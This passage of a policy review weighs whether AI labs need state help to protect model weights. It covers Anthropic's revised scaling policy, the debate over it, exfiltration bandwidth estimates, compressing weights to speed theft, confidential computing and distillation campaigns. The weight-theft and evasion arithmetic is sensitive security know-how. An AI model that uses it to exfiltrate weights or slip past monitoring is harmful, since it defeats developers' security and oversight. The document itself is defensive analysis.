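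Nevo gives two reasons why the market would not produce all this. First, a company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its model. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in a future war, the flaw does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay to find it. Second, as Aschenbrenner also argued, no company wants to slow down while its rivals don't. Nevo adds that the security commitments leading labs had published when he wrote fell far short of SL5.

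Both are reasons why companies would spend too little, and common rules could deal with the second. His case that companies cannot do the work rests on a few items in the plan, mainly the unshared anti-tamper technology, the secret methods of military testers and the intelligence on foreign operations. His view that the data centre depends on government support could mean either that the site would need the state's skills or that no investor would pay for it, and these problems require different policies.

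His plan combines information, services, facilities and a good deal of public money. Control is limited to compulsory repairs after mock attacks. He leaves open whether labs would later adopt the new tools by choice, for a subsidy or because the law required it. He first wants to make SL5 possible by having the tools built before anyone has decided to use them, and he argues that this need not slow AI development by itself. The task force has the same aim for its standard. This aim makes the proposals easier to support, since nobody has to accept a drop in productivity yet. It also postpones the question of whether the strictest measures justify the loss of speed and collaboration, which divided the experts in 2024.

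### Help for models the public has not seen

In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney, of the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask for less than Nevo does. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, published their opinion piece while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan. They worry about models that a developer is still testing or uses only for its own research, which are often more advanced than anything on sale. If China stole one, it could use the model for military or cyber operations and train cheaper models on its outputs, and so partly offset American chip controls.

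They argue that companies cannot protect these models without the government's tools, legal authority and resources. As evidence that the threat is growing, they cite the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that China-linked activity rose by 150 per cent in 2024. They also list breaches at Microsoft, the State Department and US telecommunications companies, and a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. These cases show that states and others get into important organisations, but not what a determined company could prevent, and one of the victims, the State Department, is part of the government whose help they want.

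Covino and Delaney mostly ask the government for information. Spy agencies would look for foreign attempts to attack AI developers and quickly pass on warnings through classified briefings and open channels. The NSA, CISA and the FBI would publish voluntary guidance on securing unreleased models, as US health authorities do for laboratory biosafety. Covino and Delaney also want the president to name AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector, like electricity, with a lead agency that could offer developers security services. Companies would set up a centre for sharing threat information with one another.

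They also want information to pass from labs to the government, so that officials know what a lab's internal models can do, including models the lab never plans to release. Otherwise, they write, Chinese hackers might know more about the most advanced American AI than the US government does. This reason for state involvement would hold even if labs were perfectly secure, because officials still wouldn't know what the models could do without being told.

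Their remedies seem too weak for the problem they describe. They cite experts who believe that commercial products and standard practice cannot currently protect an internet-connected system from a state. Briefings and voluntary guidance would not change that. They also do not distinguish a state's routine operations from its few top priorities. Their programme could help a lot against OC4 attackers, because a competent security team may lack only a warning about a particular group or method. It would add much less against an OC5 team using methods that the defenders' own agencies have not discovered.

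Nevo and The Cipher Brief's piece also differ on why the market falls short. According to Nevo, companies could do more but have too little reason to. According to The Cipher Brief's piece, companies already have security policies for their models but face a shortage of skilled security staff, widespread flaws in commonly used software, and an opponent with the resources of a state. Information and technical support are suited to those problems, but would do little for a company that knew about its weaknesses and chose not to fix them, which is how Harris and Harris's sources described OpenAI.

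### A shared project with allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership that could come closer to a merger, though he starts from much the same position as the other authors. In September 2024 he thought no company had reached SL3, and he expected that companies might need advice and support from their country's intelligence and security agencies, especially at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5. At this stage the government would provide information and services. Belfield would also require developers to tell the government how they protect their weights, and would tighten those rules as models grew more capable.

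He then proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies, which would carry out the largest training runs at sites with extensive security controls. The partners would agree on a pilot, run it, gradually increase the investment and eventually bring in the remaining projects. States and companies would have a strong reason to join because members would get access to the advanced chips that such training needs. The help would take the form of facilities, and once the other projects had joined, it would be hard to distinguish from control.

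Security is only one of Belfield's reasons. He expected the cost of a leading training run to rise from billions of dollars to tens of billions, more than almost any company could afford. That would leave the field to a few technology giants or to national programmes, and he thinks an allied project could be more legitimate, safer and less prone to misuse than either. He therefore objects to the market more because it would concentrate the technology in too few hands than because it would leave it poorly protected.

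Merging the labs could nonetheless make theft harder. A state that wants a leading model can target the weakest of several labs whose models are about equally good. If there were five such labs and each had a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23 per cent, assuming the thefts are independent. A single project with the same security would have a 5 per cent chance, and governments could concentrate their best testers and guards on it.

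The argument for a single project assumes that attackers would try no harder to break into it. But that project would hold everything worth stealing, so a state that might have spread its effort over five labs could direct it all at one target. An allied project would also employ people from several countries and answer to several governments, which would give foreign spies more people to approach. Separate labs could get some of the benefit without merging if they all had to meet the same strict standard, because none of them would then be an easy target.

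## What AI developers have said about needing the state

Unlike the researchers and think tanks that call for SL5, developers would have to work under it. A developer that says it needs the state is also telling the public how much to expect of the developer itself. Anthropic makes this claim in its formal safety policy, and in February 2026 it used the claim to help explain why it was giving up a commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research institute GovAI, note that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy and that eleven others have followed. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months, so a change in its policy could spread.

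One modest request Anthropic made of government, in *Frontier Model Security*, was that AI labs cooperate with the state as banks and other critical infrastructure companies do. Officials could make frontier AI a special part of the existing IT sector, and labs and agencies would then share information about well-resourced attackers. Covino and Delaney want a similar designation.

### Promises about state attackers, 2023 to 2025

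Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in September 2023 as a set of if-then promises. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft before going further. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASLs are a separate scale from RAND's similarly numbered security levels.

In 2026, Anthropic said it had recognised from the start that a single company would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible. Its example was stopping state-level attackers from misusing its models, which is a different problem from stopping them from stealing the weights. It had hoped that the dangers would be obvious by then and that governments would help.

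The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack widely without singling anyone out. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten other groups with state-like resources. The company reasoned that a model at this stage would add little to the harm such attackers could already do.

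The same update narrowed the standard further. According to Anthropic's list of versions, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded until May 2025 were "highly sophisticated" ones working for a state. The update excluded anyone a state had compromised, and any employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic put ASL-3 protections into effect that month. Its report on them mentions limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, and says the security measures protect weights against non-state attackers.

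Anthropic planned to protect against state attackers at ASL-4. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it required at least that level of security once a model could dramatically speed up AI research, defined as two years of progress in one. It added that stronger security might be necessary. Anthropic had not yet written down what ASL-4 involved, but it said it believed the policy's required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", and it made no exception there for safeguards against states.

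A footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

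### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it would separate what it planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It had implemented ASL-3 by itself at a reasonable cost, but said the higher levels might be impossible to implement without collective action. It quoted RAND's conclusion about SL5 to show the scale of the problem.

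Anthropic gave two other reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for strict measures, and the political climate had turned against regulation. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the same division. The differences are greatest for a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

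| Question | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What security should such a model have? | At least ASL-4, to protect weights from state-level attackers | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| What does Anthropic itself promise? | To meet the standard before training or deploying the model | To complete research projects on extreme security, and to log and monitor its internal AI development |
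| What if rivals do less? | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, if it says so and presses for regulation | Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone |

The RAND quotation does not exactly match the commitment that Anthropic gave up. RAND called SL5 impossible in 2024, but Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4, which RAND does not say a company needs the government to reach. Anthropic can reply that in version 2.2 it promised protection from "state-level adversaries" without excluding their highest-priority operations, and only SL5 is meant to stop most of those. Anthropic had also warned that ASL-4 might not be enough. Both readings are possible because nobody had defined ASL-4, but the case for dropping the commitment is much weaker if ASL-4 meant SL4.

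The new recommendations also suggest an unusual way governments could help, which is by accepting a credible safety regime. Version 3.4 would adjust the required security to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by such a regime, so developers and states inside it would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If China accepted it, for example, labs would have less to defend against, without any agency having to guard a data centre. Anthropic doesn't explain how anyone would verify that a state had stopped spying, which would be hard.

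In the policy, Anthropic mainly asks for outside oversight of every leading developer. It thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. If national regulation does this, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules. It suggests that standards bodies or auditors might do it in the short term through voluntary schemes. Such oversight would constrain leading labs, unlike the help RAND had in mind, which would strengthen their defences.

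### Karnofsky's explanation

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked on the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. His post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, gives his own views, not the company's.

He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the thresholds that called for protection from states within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time unless the company paused AI development, possibly for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. For instance, it might have to offer its models only in very limited settings.

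He also thought that Anthropic would do little good by pausing alone. Some companies close behind it would see an opportunity. Policymakers would be unlikely to take the pause as a warning, because Anthropic could not prove that its models were dangerous and would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Under Anthropic's old promise, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered a pause or slowdown, so Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He does not think this led the company to make unreasonable decisions. Preparation for ASL-4 had also stalled, because the goal was so distant that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

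He also has doubts about the emphasis on weights. ASL-3 led Anthropic to build up its security staff, which he thinks was good, but it also concentrated effort on a few measures, especially limits on outgoing data. He worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks. He accepts some responsibility, since he had earlier stressed weight security.

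When Karnofsky says that Anthropic cannot keep out the most capable state attackers, he mostly means that it cannot do so while keeping up with its rivals. He cites RAND on how extreme the necessary measures would be, but his reasons for not adopting them are speed and competition. Classified briefings or mock attacks by the NSA would do little to relieve those pressures. A law that slowed every leading developer equally would do more, but it would have to cover foreign labs to relieve them fully.

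Karnofsky's two-year estimate is also more persuasive for SL5 than for SL4. Harris and Harris's expert gave an estimate for SL4 under which a lab that began in February 2026 could finish between August 2027 and February 2028 at the earliest, just inside Karnofsky's window. The work would have been expensive and might have overrun, but the estimate does not rule out finishing in time.

Karnofsky thinks regulators would be mostly right to conclude that companies' safety promises are empty and that companies cannot keep the risks low without regulation. He would rather regulators knew this.

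### The goals that replaced the promise

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals on which it grades its own progress. The most ambitious security work was two "moonshot" research projects, which it had chosen and begun by April 2026. One was a prototype of how its research would run under extreme security, with no connection to outside networks. The other was a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, to make tampering easier to detect.

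In May Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September and reassigned the staff to more general security improvements. It also reported that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is compatible with that view, because it depends on such a network but aims only for 2028 or 2029. Anthropic worries that powerful AI may arrive before such a network is ready.

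By 19 October 2026 the company judged that it had broadly achieved both goals. It had built test environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though without the physical security to match. It planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, and had begun putting other controls from the project into regular use. The second project had produced a working check on the outputs of deployed models, and related tests had found one rare, harmless fault.

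The largest remaining security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027. In October the company added the physical security of data centres to this work, because it is building more of its own. The roadmap also calls it plausible that AI systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before the July deadline. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have required protection from states for a model of roughly that kind.

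Anthropic can do all of these things by itself. The two policy goals in the October roadmap involve requests to governments, but neither concerns protecting weights. A proposal due in December 2026 will cover how governments can support independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, and a framework due in January 2027 will offer ways to control the pace of AI development.

### Does "we cannot do it alone" justify the change?

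Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception in the footnote, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks and plans, which they think was the best choice. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they believe the public lost less than it seemed to.

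They add that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's stronger safeguards where the cost would be comparable, so it would have to respond if another lab showed that SL4 was affordable.

Many commenters under Karnofsky's post disagreed. One argued that commitments exist for the times when keeping them no longer looks sensible, and compared them to nuclear deterrence, where a threat works only if the other side believes the country would retaliate even when doing so had become pointless. On this view, a credible promise to pause might have changed how rivals behaved, and the promise had already failed by the time Anthropic asked whether pausing was worthwhile. This argument assumes that rivals respond to such promises, and Karnofsky thinks some of them would have raced ahead anyway.

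Another commenter drew on Karnofsky's own account to argue that if the prospect of a costly pause tempts a company to play down its risks, outsiders should doubt that it can govern itself. Removing the pause would take away the temptation, the commenter wrote, but the company might still release dangerous models. Karnofsky replied that people often feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that this does not prove a failure of governance. He also denied that a more flexible policy is necessarily more reckless.

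Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the debate took place, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had also told him that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not. He had answered that the goal was out of reach and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. By his account, they dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security chief.

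Habryka thinks Anthropic's promise did harm while it lasted. When people told him that America had to beat China to powerful AI, he would reply that China would simply steal the weights. They answered that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. Habryka believes some of them would have chosen a different strategy if everyone had understood that no lab could resist a state without drastic measures. He doesn't say how many, and a commenter who worked on government and AI security said Anthropic's policy had never come up in similar discussions. If Habryka is even partly right, a developer can also do harm by claiming that it doesn't need government help.

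Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier remarks Habryka had cited as an example, replied that he had been describing what the policy said at the time. The policy did state when Anthropic would pause, and the company had since changed it. He added that the approach had always depended on governments turning such policies into law, which he now considered extremely unlikely. Habryka answered that a company has not committed itself to a rule it can rewrite at any time.

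The two sides agree more than the tone of the thread suggests. Habryka's agreement supports Anthropic's claim better than another statement from the company would, because he had no wish to excuse Anthropic and had called the security goal unachievable while its staff were defending it. But it supports only part of the claim, since neither he nor Karnofsky shows that government help would have made the goal achievable. They disagree about what a developer should do when it cannot protect its models. Habryka thinks a time will come when a company ought to pause alone.

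Williams and Freund make a narrower criticism that is harder for Anthropic to answer. If only collective action can solve the problem, the company should be campaigning harder for strong regulation, and its efforts seemed to them to fall short of what its own argument implies. It could also have made more commitments of its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals. This would not have been entirely new, since in version 2.2 Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or related tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for its decisions but decides for itself what a good argument is.

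A company may be unable to keep out the most capable state attackers alone. That is a fair reason not to promise to stop development indefinitely while others continue, but it doesn't justify having no date for reaching SL4. A company that expects to fall short of the highest security level can still commit to SL4, the level below it. Anthropic's research projects are meant to explore security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but its published goals set no date for achieving protection from a state.

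### What a developer gains from the claim

One commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned money, and wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, stood to become a billionaire when the company went public and that Karnofsky stood to benefit through his marriage. Another suggested a less selfish motive. People at Anthropic have pledged large donations, so going public successfully could pay for a great deal of AI safety research, which might make softer public positions seem worthwhile. Neither comment shows that Karnofsky's reasons are wrong, but both are grounds for wanting evidence from people who don't share his interests.

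RAND supplies some of that evidence, though it is less independent of the industry than Anthropic's quotation suggests. Nearly half of its interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, most of them in senior security posts. They might benefit from a finding that security needs far more money, and their employers from a finding that no company could be expected to succeed alone. The other interviewees included government specialists, who had their own interest in a larger role for the state.

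How much a developer gains from government help depends on the kind it requests. Government warnings about foreign spies cost it little and place no obligations on it. A data centre built with public money, as Nevo proposes, would save it a very large expense. Rules that bind all developers would add the least expense for those that already spend the most on security, and would put rivals that spend less at a disadvantage. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to favour rules that it also thinks are right.

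A developer has more reason to avoid supervision than anything else, and government testing and government-owned sites both tend to bring it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 must have made dependence on the state look riskier. Anthropic's requests mostly limit the role of security officials. It favours information sharing, transparency, independent evaluators and regulation of the whole industry, none of which puts an intelligence agency in charge of its security.

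On the other hand, the claim has drawbacks for Anthropic that a purely self-interested company might have avoided. Anthropic told its customers that it could not guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers, and it gave legislators a quotable reason to regulate it. When a commenter asked what Anthropic was doing about Karnofsky's statement that companies cannot be left to manage these risks, a defender listed its support for regulation, its funding of political groups that favour regulation, its trials of outside audits and its opposition to moratoriums on state AI laws. The commenter replied that none of these would force Anthropic to stop training a dangerous model.

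The timing can support either side of the argument over whether Anthropic was looking for an excuse. It dropped the promise when its leaders thought the thresholds might be only two years away, as a company looking for an excuse would have done. But Karnofsky says he had been pressing for the change since February 2025, and the footnote would have let the company abandon the promise later with less public argument. He thought a last-minute change would have sent a worse signal to other developers.

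Outsiders could judge the claim better if they knew which measures Anthropic had tried, which it had rejected as too expensive and which it could not carry out without a government. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar list for a hypothetical lab. Anthropic has blacked out parts of its roadmap, partly to hide its defences from attackers, and shares the full text only with its board, its full-time staff and the trust that helps oversee the company. Embedded evaluators could check the claim without publishing the details, if their access covers security as well as the models.

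## The view that companies can protect model weights without state control of their security

About a year before Anthropic stopped promising to protect its models from states, Miles Brundage argued in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a narrower promise was achievable. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote the essay soon after the company released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He uses "security doomers", half jokingly, to mean people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it.

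Brundage calls their view reasonable and accepts most of their evidence. An attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. Iran took serious steps to protect its uranium plant at Natanz, but Israel and the United States still sabotaged it. The operation reportedly cost about a billion dollars, the maximum RAND assumes for an OC5 operation. Brundage also accepts that a company a few months ahead of its nearest rival will refuse any security measure that halves the speed of its research or drives its researchers to a competitor. He expects companies to fail to stop the best state attackers if each does only what it can afford, so his optimism depends on companies having less to protect and sharing the cost.

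### Protecting the weights and letting most ideas go

Brundage suspects that it would cost too much to protect a large share of algorithmic secrets, because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. He would still guard some of them for a while, and he wants ordinary good security for things like customer data. But he would focus the large, industry-wide effort on the weights of a few models, such as those that cost billions of dollars or handle very sensitive work. He values open models and doesn't want every AI system locked up.

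He thinks this gives up less than it seems to. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing hardware to apply it, and governments can control hardware fairly well. Most of that hardware runs finished models instead of training new ones. He argues that, in the end, it matters who has the most capable weights.

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted to protect insights first. If better algorithms halve the computing needed about every eight months, as estimated, a rival that was eight months behind on methods and stole all of them could in principle get roughly twice as much from its chips. With a tenth as many chips as the American labs, it would still be far behind, but with an equal number, the theft would wipe out their lead. Losing the ideas is therefore a small loss only while the gap in chips stays large. Brundage's forecast that American companies will pull further ahead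 assumes that the US government keeps its export controls, so his plan depends on one state policy even though it leaves security to the companies.

He also defines success differently from RAND. He wants stealing a model to cost much more than making an equivalent one, as with nuclear weapons, where a state does better to build its own than to try to steal one. This standard gets harder to meet as models become more expensive. If a model cost $2 billion to create, theft would have to cost more than that, and $2 billion is already twice RAND's largest budget for an OC5 operation. A country short of chips might also pay a great deal to steal a model that it couldn't train at any price.

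### The size of the file and the speed of the exit

Brundage thinks weights are easier to defend than most secrets because the files are huge and few people need to handle them. Almost everyone who uses a model, including most researchers at the company that made it, only sends it requests and reads the replies. A developer can therefore keep the weights inside a data centre and limit how fast data can leave, as the SL5 draft standard proposes.

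Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief would need about 44 hours to send it out at 100 megabits a second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

The same limit also applies to honest traffic. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 5,000 words. At six bytes a word, with traffic spread evenly over the day, the trade-off looks like this:

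| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 2 terabytes | People the service could supply with text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | About 36 million |
| 10 megabits a second | 19 days | About 3.6 million |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | About 360,000 |

A company could easily work within the strictest limit for a model that only its own researchers use, unless they ran large numbers of AI agents that produced far more text than a person reads. A popular product would need a much looser limit, especially if it handled pictures, speech or video. But a thief on a busy connection would have to hide the stolen data among legitimate traffic, and one who could take only 1 per cent of a 100-megabit connection without attracting attention would also need 185 days.

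The calculation leaves out several things that favour the thief. An employee could carry 2 terabytes out on a portable drive, and an intruder could steal the equipment itself, so neither would need the network. A smaller model, with 100 billion parameters stored at one byte each, would take only about nine days to transfer at 1 megabit a second. Brown and colleagues also estimate that attackers could shrink weights to between a sixteenth and a hundredth of their size with little loss of quality, which would cut the 185 days in the example to between two and twelve. However, they tested this only on small models and assumed no hardware protection.

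Even the full 185 days is useful only if somebody notices the theft in that time. Brown and colleagues recommend hiding a watermark in the weights, which is cheap and would help a developer prove afterwards that a model was stolen, but would not stop the theft.

Brundage would fill some of these gaps by requiring several people to approve any transfer of weights, posting guards at the site, and letting nobody near the chips unless others watch everything they do. He also wants equipment at both ends of each cable to block all but the expected kinds of data. These measures cover what a speed limit cannot, but they again require trustworthy staff, the part of security that Thiergart and colleagues most doubted private companies could provide.

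### Letting answers out and keeping the model in

By May 2025, Anthropic had begun limiting outgoing data. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company wrote that it expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would struggle to remove the weights before being detected, even after otherwise breaking deep into its systems, so they were not yet that low when introduced. It also reported that the limits had usefully forced staff to find out how data was leaving its systems.

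A limit on how fast data can leave works better when the developer also checks what is leaving. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting a message out of a server only if it matches a request that came in, and checking the identity of people with special access. Anthropic's later research project on tracing outputs to a particular set of weights serves a similar purpose.

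Developers could also compress legitimate replies. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that text compresses far better than weights do. The team, which includes two Anthropic employees, used language models to compress chat text to about a tenth of its size without losing a word. At that rate, a developer could serve the same customers through a connection a tenth as fast, and the 185 days in the illustration would become about five years for an uncompressed model.

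Rinberg and colleagues also tested a far narrower channel, through which the strong model sends only yes or no. A weaker model drafts an answer to a problem, asks the strong model ten questions about its own reasoning, and revises the answer after reading the replies, which total ten bits. Of the problems that the strong model could solve and the weaker one could not, the weaker model solved 23 to 72 per cent on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones with this help.

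The strong model helped less than these figures suggest. When the weak model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the tests. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions, it recovered 6.5 per cent of the problems alone and 7.9 per cent with the strong model's replies. On competition mathematics it did better alone. The strong model could also see the correct answer when it replied, which it could not do in normal use. A developer that limited its best model's output this tightly would lose most of the advantage of having a better model. Rinberg and colleagues propose stricter limits for more capable models, but they note that this might not help if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous.

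### How far confidential computing had got by 2026

A limit on outgoing data slows down a thief who has already reached the weights, while confidential computing is meant to stop the thief from reading them at all. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so anyone who controls the machine can copy it. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of a protected area with keys that the machine's operator never holds. The hardware then issues a signed record of the software running there, called an attestation. The owner of the weights checks this record before sending the protected area the keys to decrypt them.

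AI models run mostly on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover those too. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's system encrypts data moving between the main processor and the graphics chips, and between graphics chips. It protects weights throughout their use, including while they are in the graphics chips' memory.

*CloakLM* (2026) explains that Blackwell and the earlier Hopper chips keep the weights unencrypted in their memory and only control which software may read them. Encrypting the weights there would slow every step of the model's work too much. The access control should be enough against an intruder who has taken over the operating system, but it is less reassuring against a state that can get hold of the hardware.

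Speed is no longer the main obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of less than 7 per cent on a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none on one with 70 billion. In 2025 Brundage wrote that, by all accounts, the available features could not handle models of the size companies sell. The newer results are encouraging, but the trillion-parameter model in the illustration is about fourteen times the size of the larger model tested. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) judges protected hardware workable for smaller models but says the largest ones still need better protection on the graphics chips.

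Companies were trying to close the gap themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists joint projects between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic to bring confidential computing into their commercial services. It also found that working products still lagged well behind demonstrations. Manufacturers had no common standard for attestation, and most projects covered running a model but not training one.

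This partly supports Brundage's belief that companies can do the work. Hospitals, banks and governments increasingly want proof that an AI provider cannot read their data, so developers and cloud companies have a commercial reason to build the technology. Their customers have much less reason to pay for chips that a foreign intelligence service couldn't open. Commercial demand may therefore produce most of the confidential computing technology that SL5 requires, but not all of it.

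Gekker and colleagues think that existing hardware protection was not designed for long attacks by the most capable states. They propose a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside, with no general-purpose software that an intruder could take over. RAND suggested something similar in 2024. The finished device is probably several years away, and leading firms estimate that resistance to tampering by states will take 18 months to four years to develop.

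The module would also need a safe way to answer questions, which nobody has yet worked out. Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure the internet, which companies routinely protect even though billions of people rely on them. The comparison is fair with respect to access, because very few people need to handle either. But Gekker and colleagues point out that decades of research went into proving that a sealed device can use a key without revealing it. No comparable research exists for AI models, whose replies always reveal something about them.

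### Copying a model through its answers

If a model's replies reveal enough, a rival can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation, without stealing the weights. The objection that this makes protecting weights pointless became common after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. Some people suspected that R1 had learned from OpenAI's o1. Brundage answered that people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation. He had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek had copied o1 and, even if it had, R1 did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expected some attackers to find distillation insufficient and try to steal the weights. He also admitted that it seemed hard to defend against distillation without making the product less useful.

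The September 2026 warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI strengthens the objection. The agencies say that six Chinese companies drew billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests, and they call distillation the "critical core" of those companies' development work. They allege that DeepSeek used it to train R1 and that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

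If the agencies are right, Brundage was too relaxed about the scale of distillation. They say that it made development much faster and cheaper, but in their public account of the campaigns against American models they do not estimate how well the Chinese models would have done without it, so its effect is harder to judge than its scale. Their list of the models that DeepSeek supposedly used for R1 and another model, V3, also looks careless, because it leaves out o1 and includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released months after R1. GPT-5 cannot have helped to train the original R1, though the agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

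*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), published a month before the warning, gives distillation a smaller role. Fedasiuk thinks distillation helped Chinese companies get started on reasoning models, but that R1's efficiency gains came mainly from a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In his view, stopping the campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He also considers a ban on distillation unenforceable, since any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data, so he would punish the fraud that companies use to get access. The agencies have secret evidence that Fedasiuk lacks, but they also had a reason to stress the danger, because they wanted companies to act.

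In describing the campaigns, the agencies do not accuse the six companies of stealing weights. A company with Claude's weights could have questioned the model on its own computers as often as it liked, so these companies' distillation efforts are slight evidence that they had no stolen copies. But an intelligence service might steal weights and keep them from commercial companies, so this evidence does little to settle whether Harris and Harris are right that Chinese spies have penetrated every leading lab.

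Distillation also requires access to the model's replies, so outsiders cannot distill a model that a developer uses only for its own research, the kind that Covino and Delaney most wanted to protect. Brundage does not use this argument, but it supports his position better than his doubts about DeepSeek do. Protecting the weights of a model on public sale does not prevent distillation, but distillation is slower than theft. The distiller has to supply its own chips and train its own model, while someone who steals the weights gets the original immediately.

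Companies can do a good deal about distillation, the slower route. The agencies recommend looking for accounts that run day and night without human pauses or that reach their maximum use as soon as they open. A developer can then subtly change its replies to suspected distillers or, according to Help Net Security, quietly switch them to a weaker model. A mistake would give an honest heavy user worse answers without explanation, the loss of usefulness Brundage expected. Chinese companies also spread their requests over many providers, so no single developer sees the whole pattern. The agencies therefore want AI companies, cloud firms and governments to compare what they see.

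### Less help, or none?

The people who most clearly reject the claim that developers need the state are the RAND interviewees who thought SL3 would stop every attacker. Brundage does not go that far. He says that companies cannot afford to secure everything against every attacker, "at least if they're trying to sort it out themselves", and the help he wants from governments is mostly financial:

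- research money for confidential computing, which philanthropists could also provide
- tax credits or other incentives for chip companies to make the technology ready for real products sooner
- a commitment to consider whether suppliers offer it when awarding government contracts
- free, well-documented software that shows companies how to let staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy it

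He also wants governments to lead companies in dividing up the problem and publishing their results, so that no company has to solve it alone. He cites as a precedent the help that countries with good nuclear security give to others, since almost nobody gains from a poorly guarded bomb. These proposals would not put officials inside labs, and he thinks requiring security clearances for all staff would be unworkable because so many are not US citizens.

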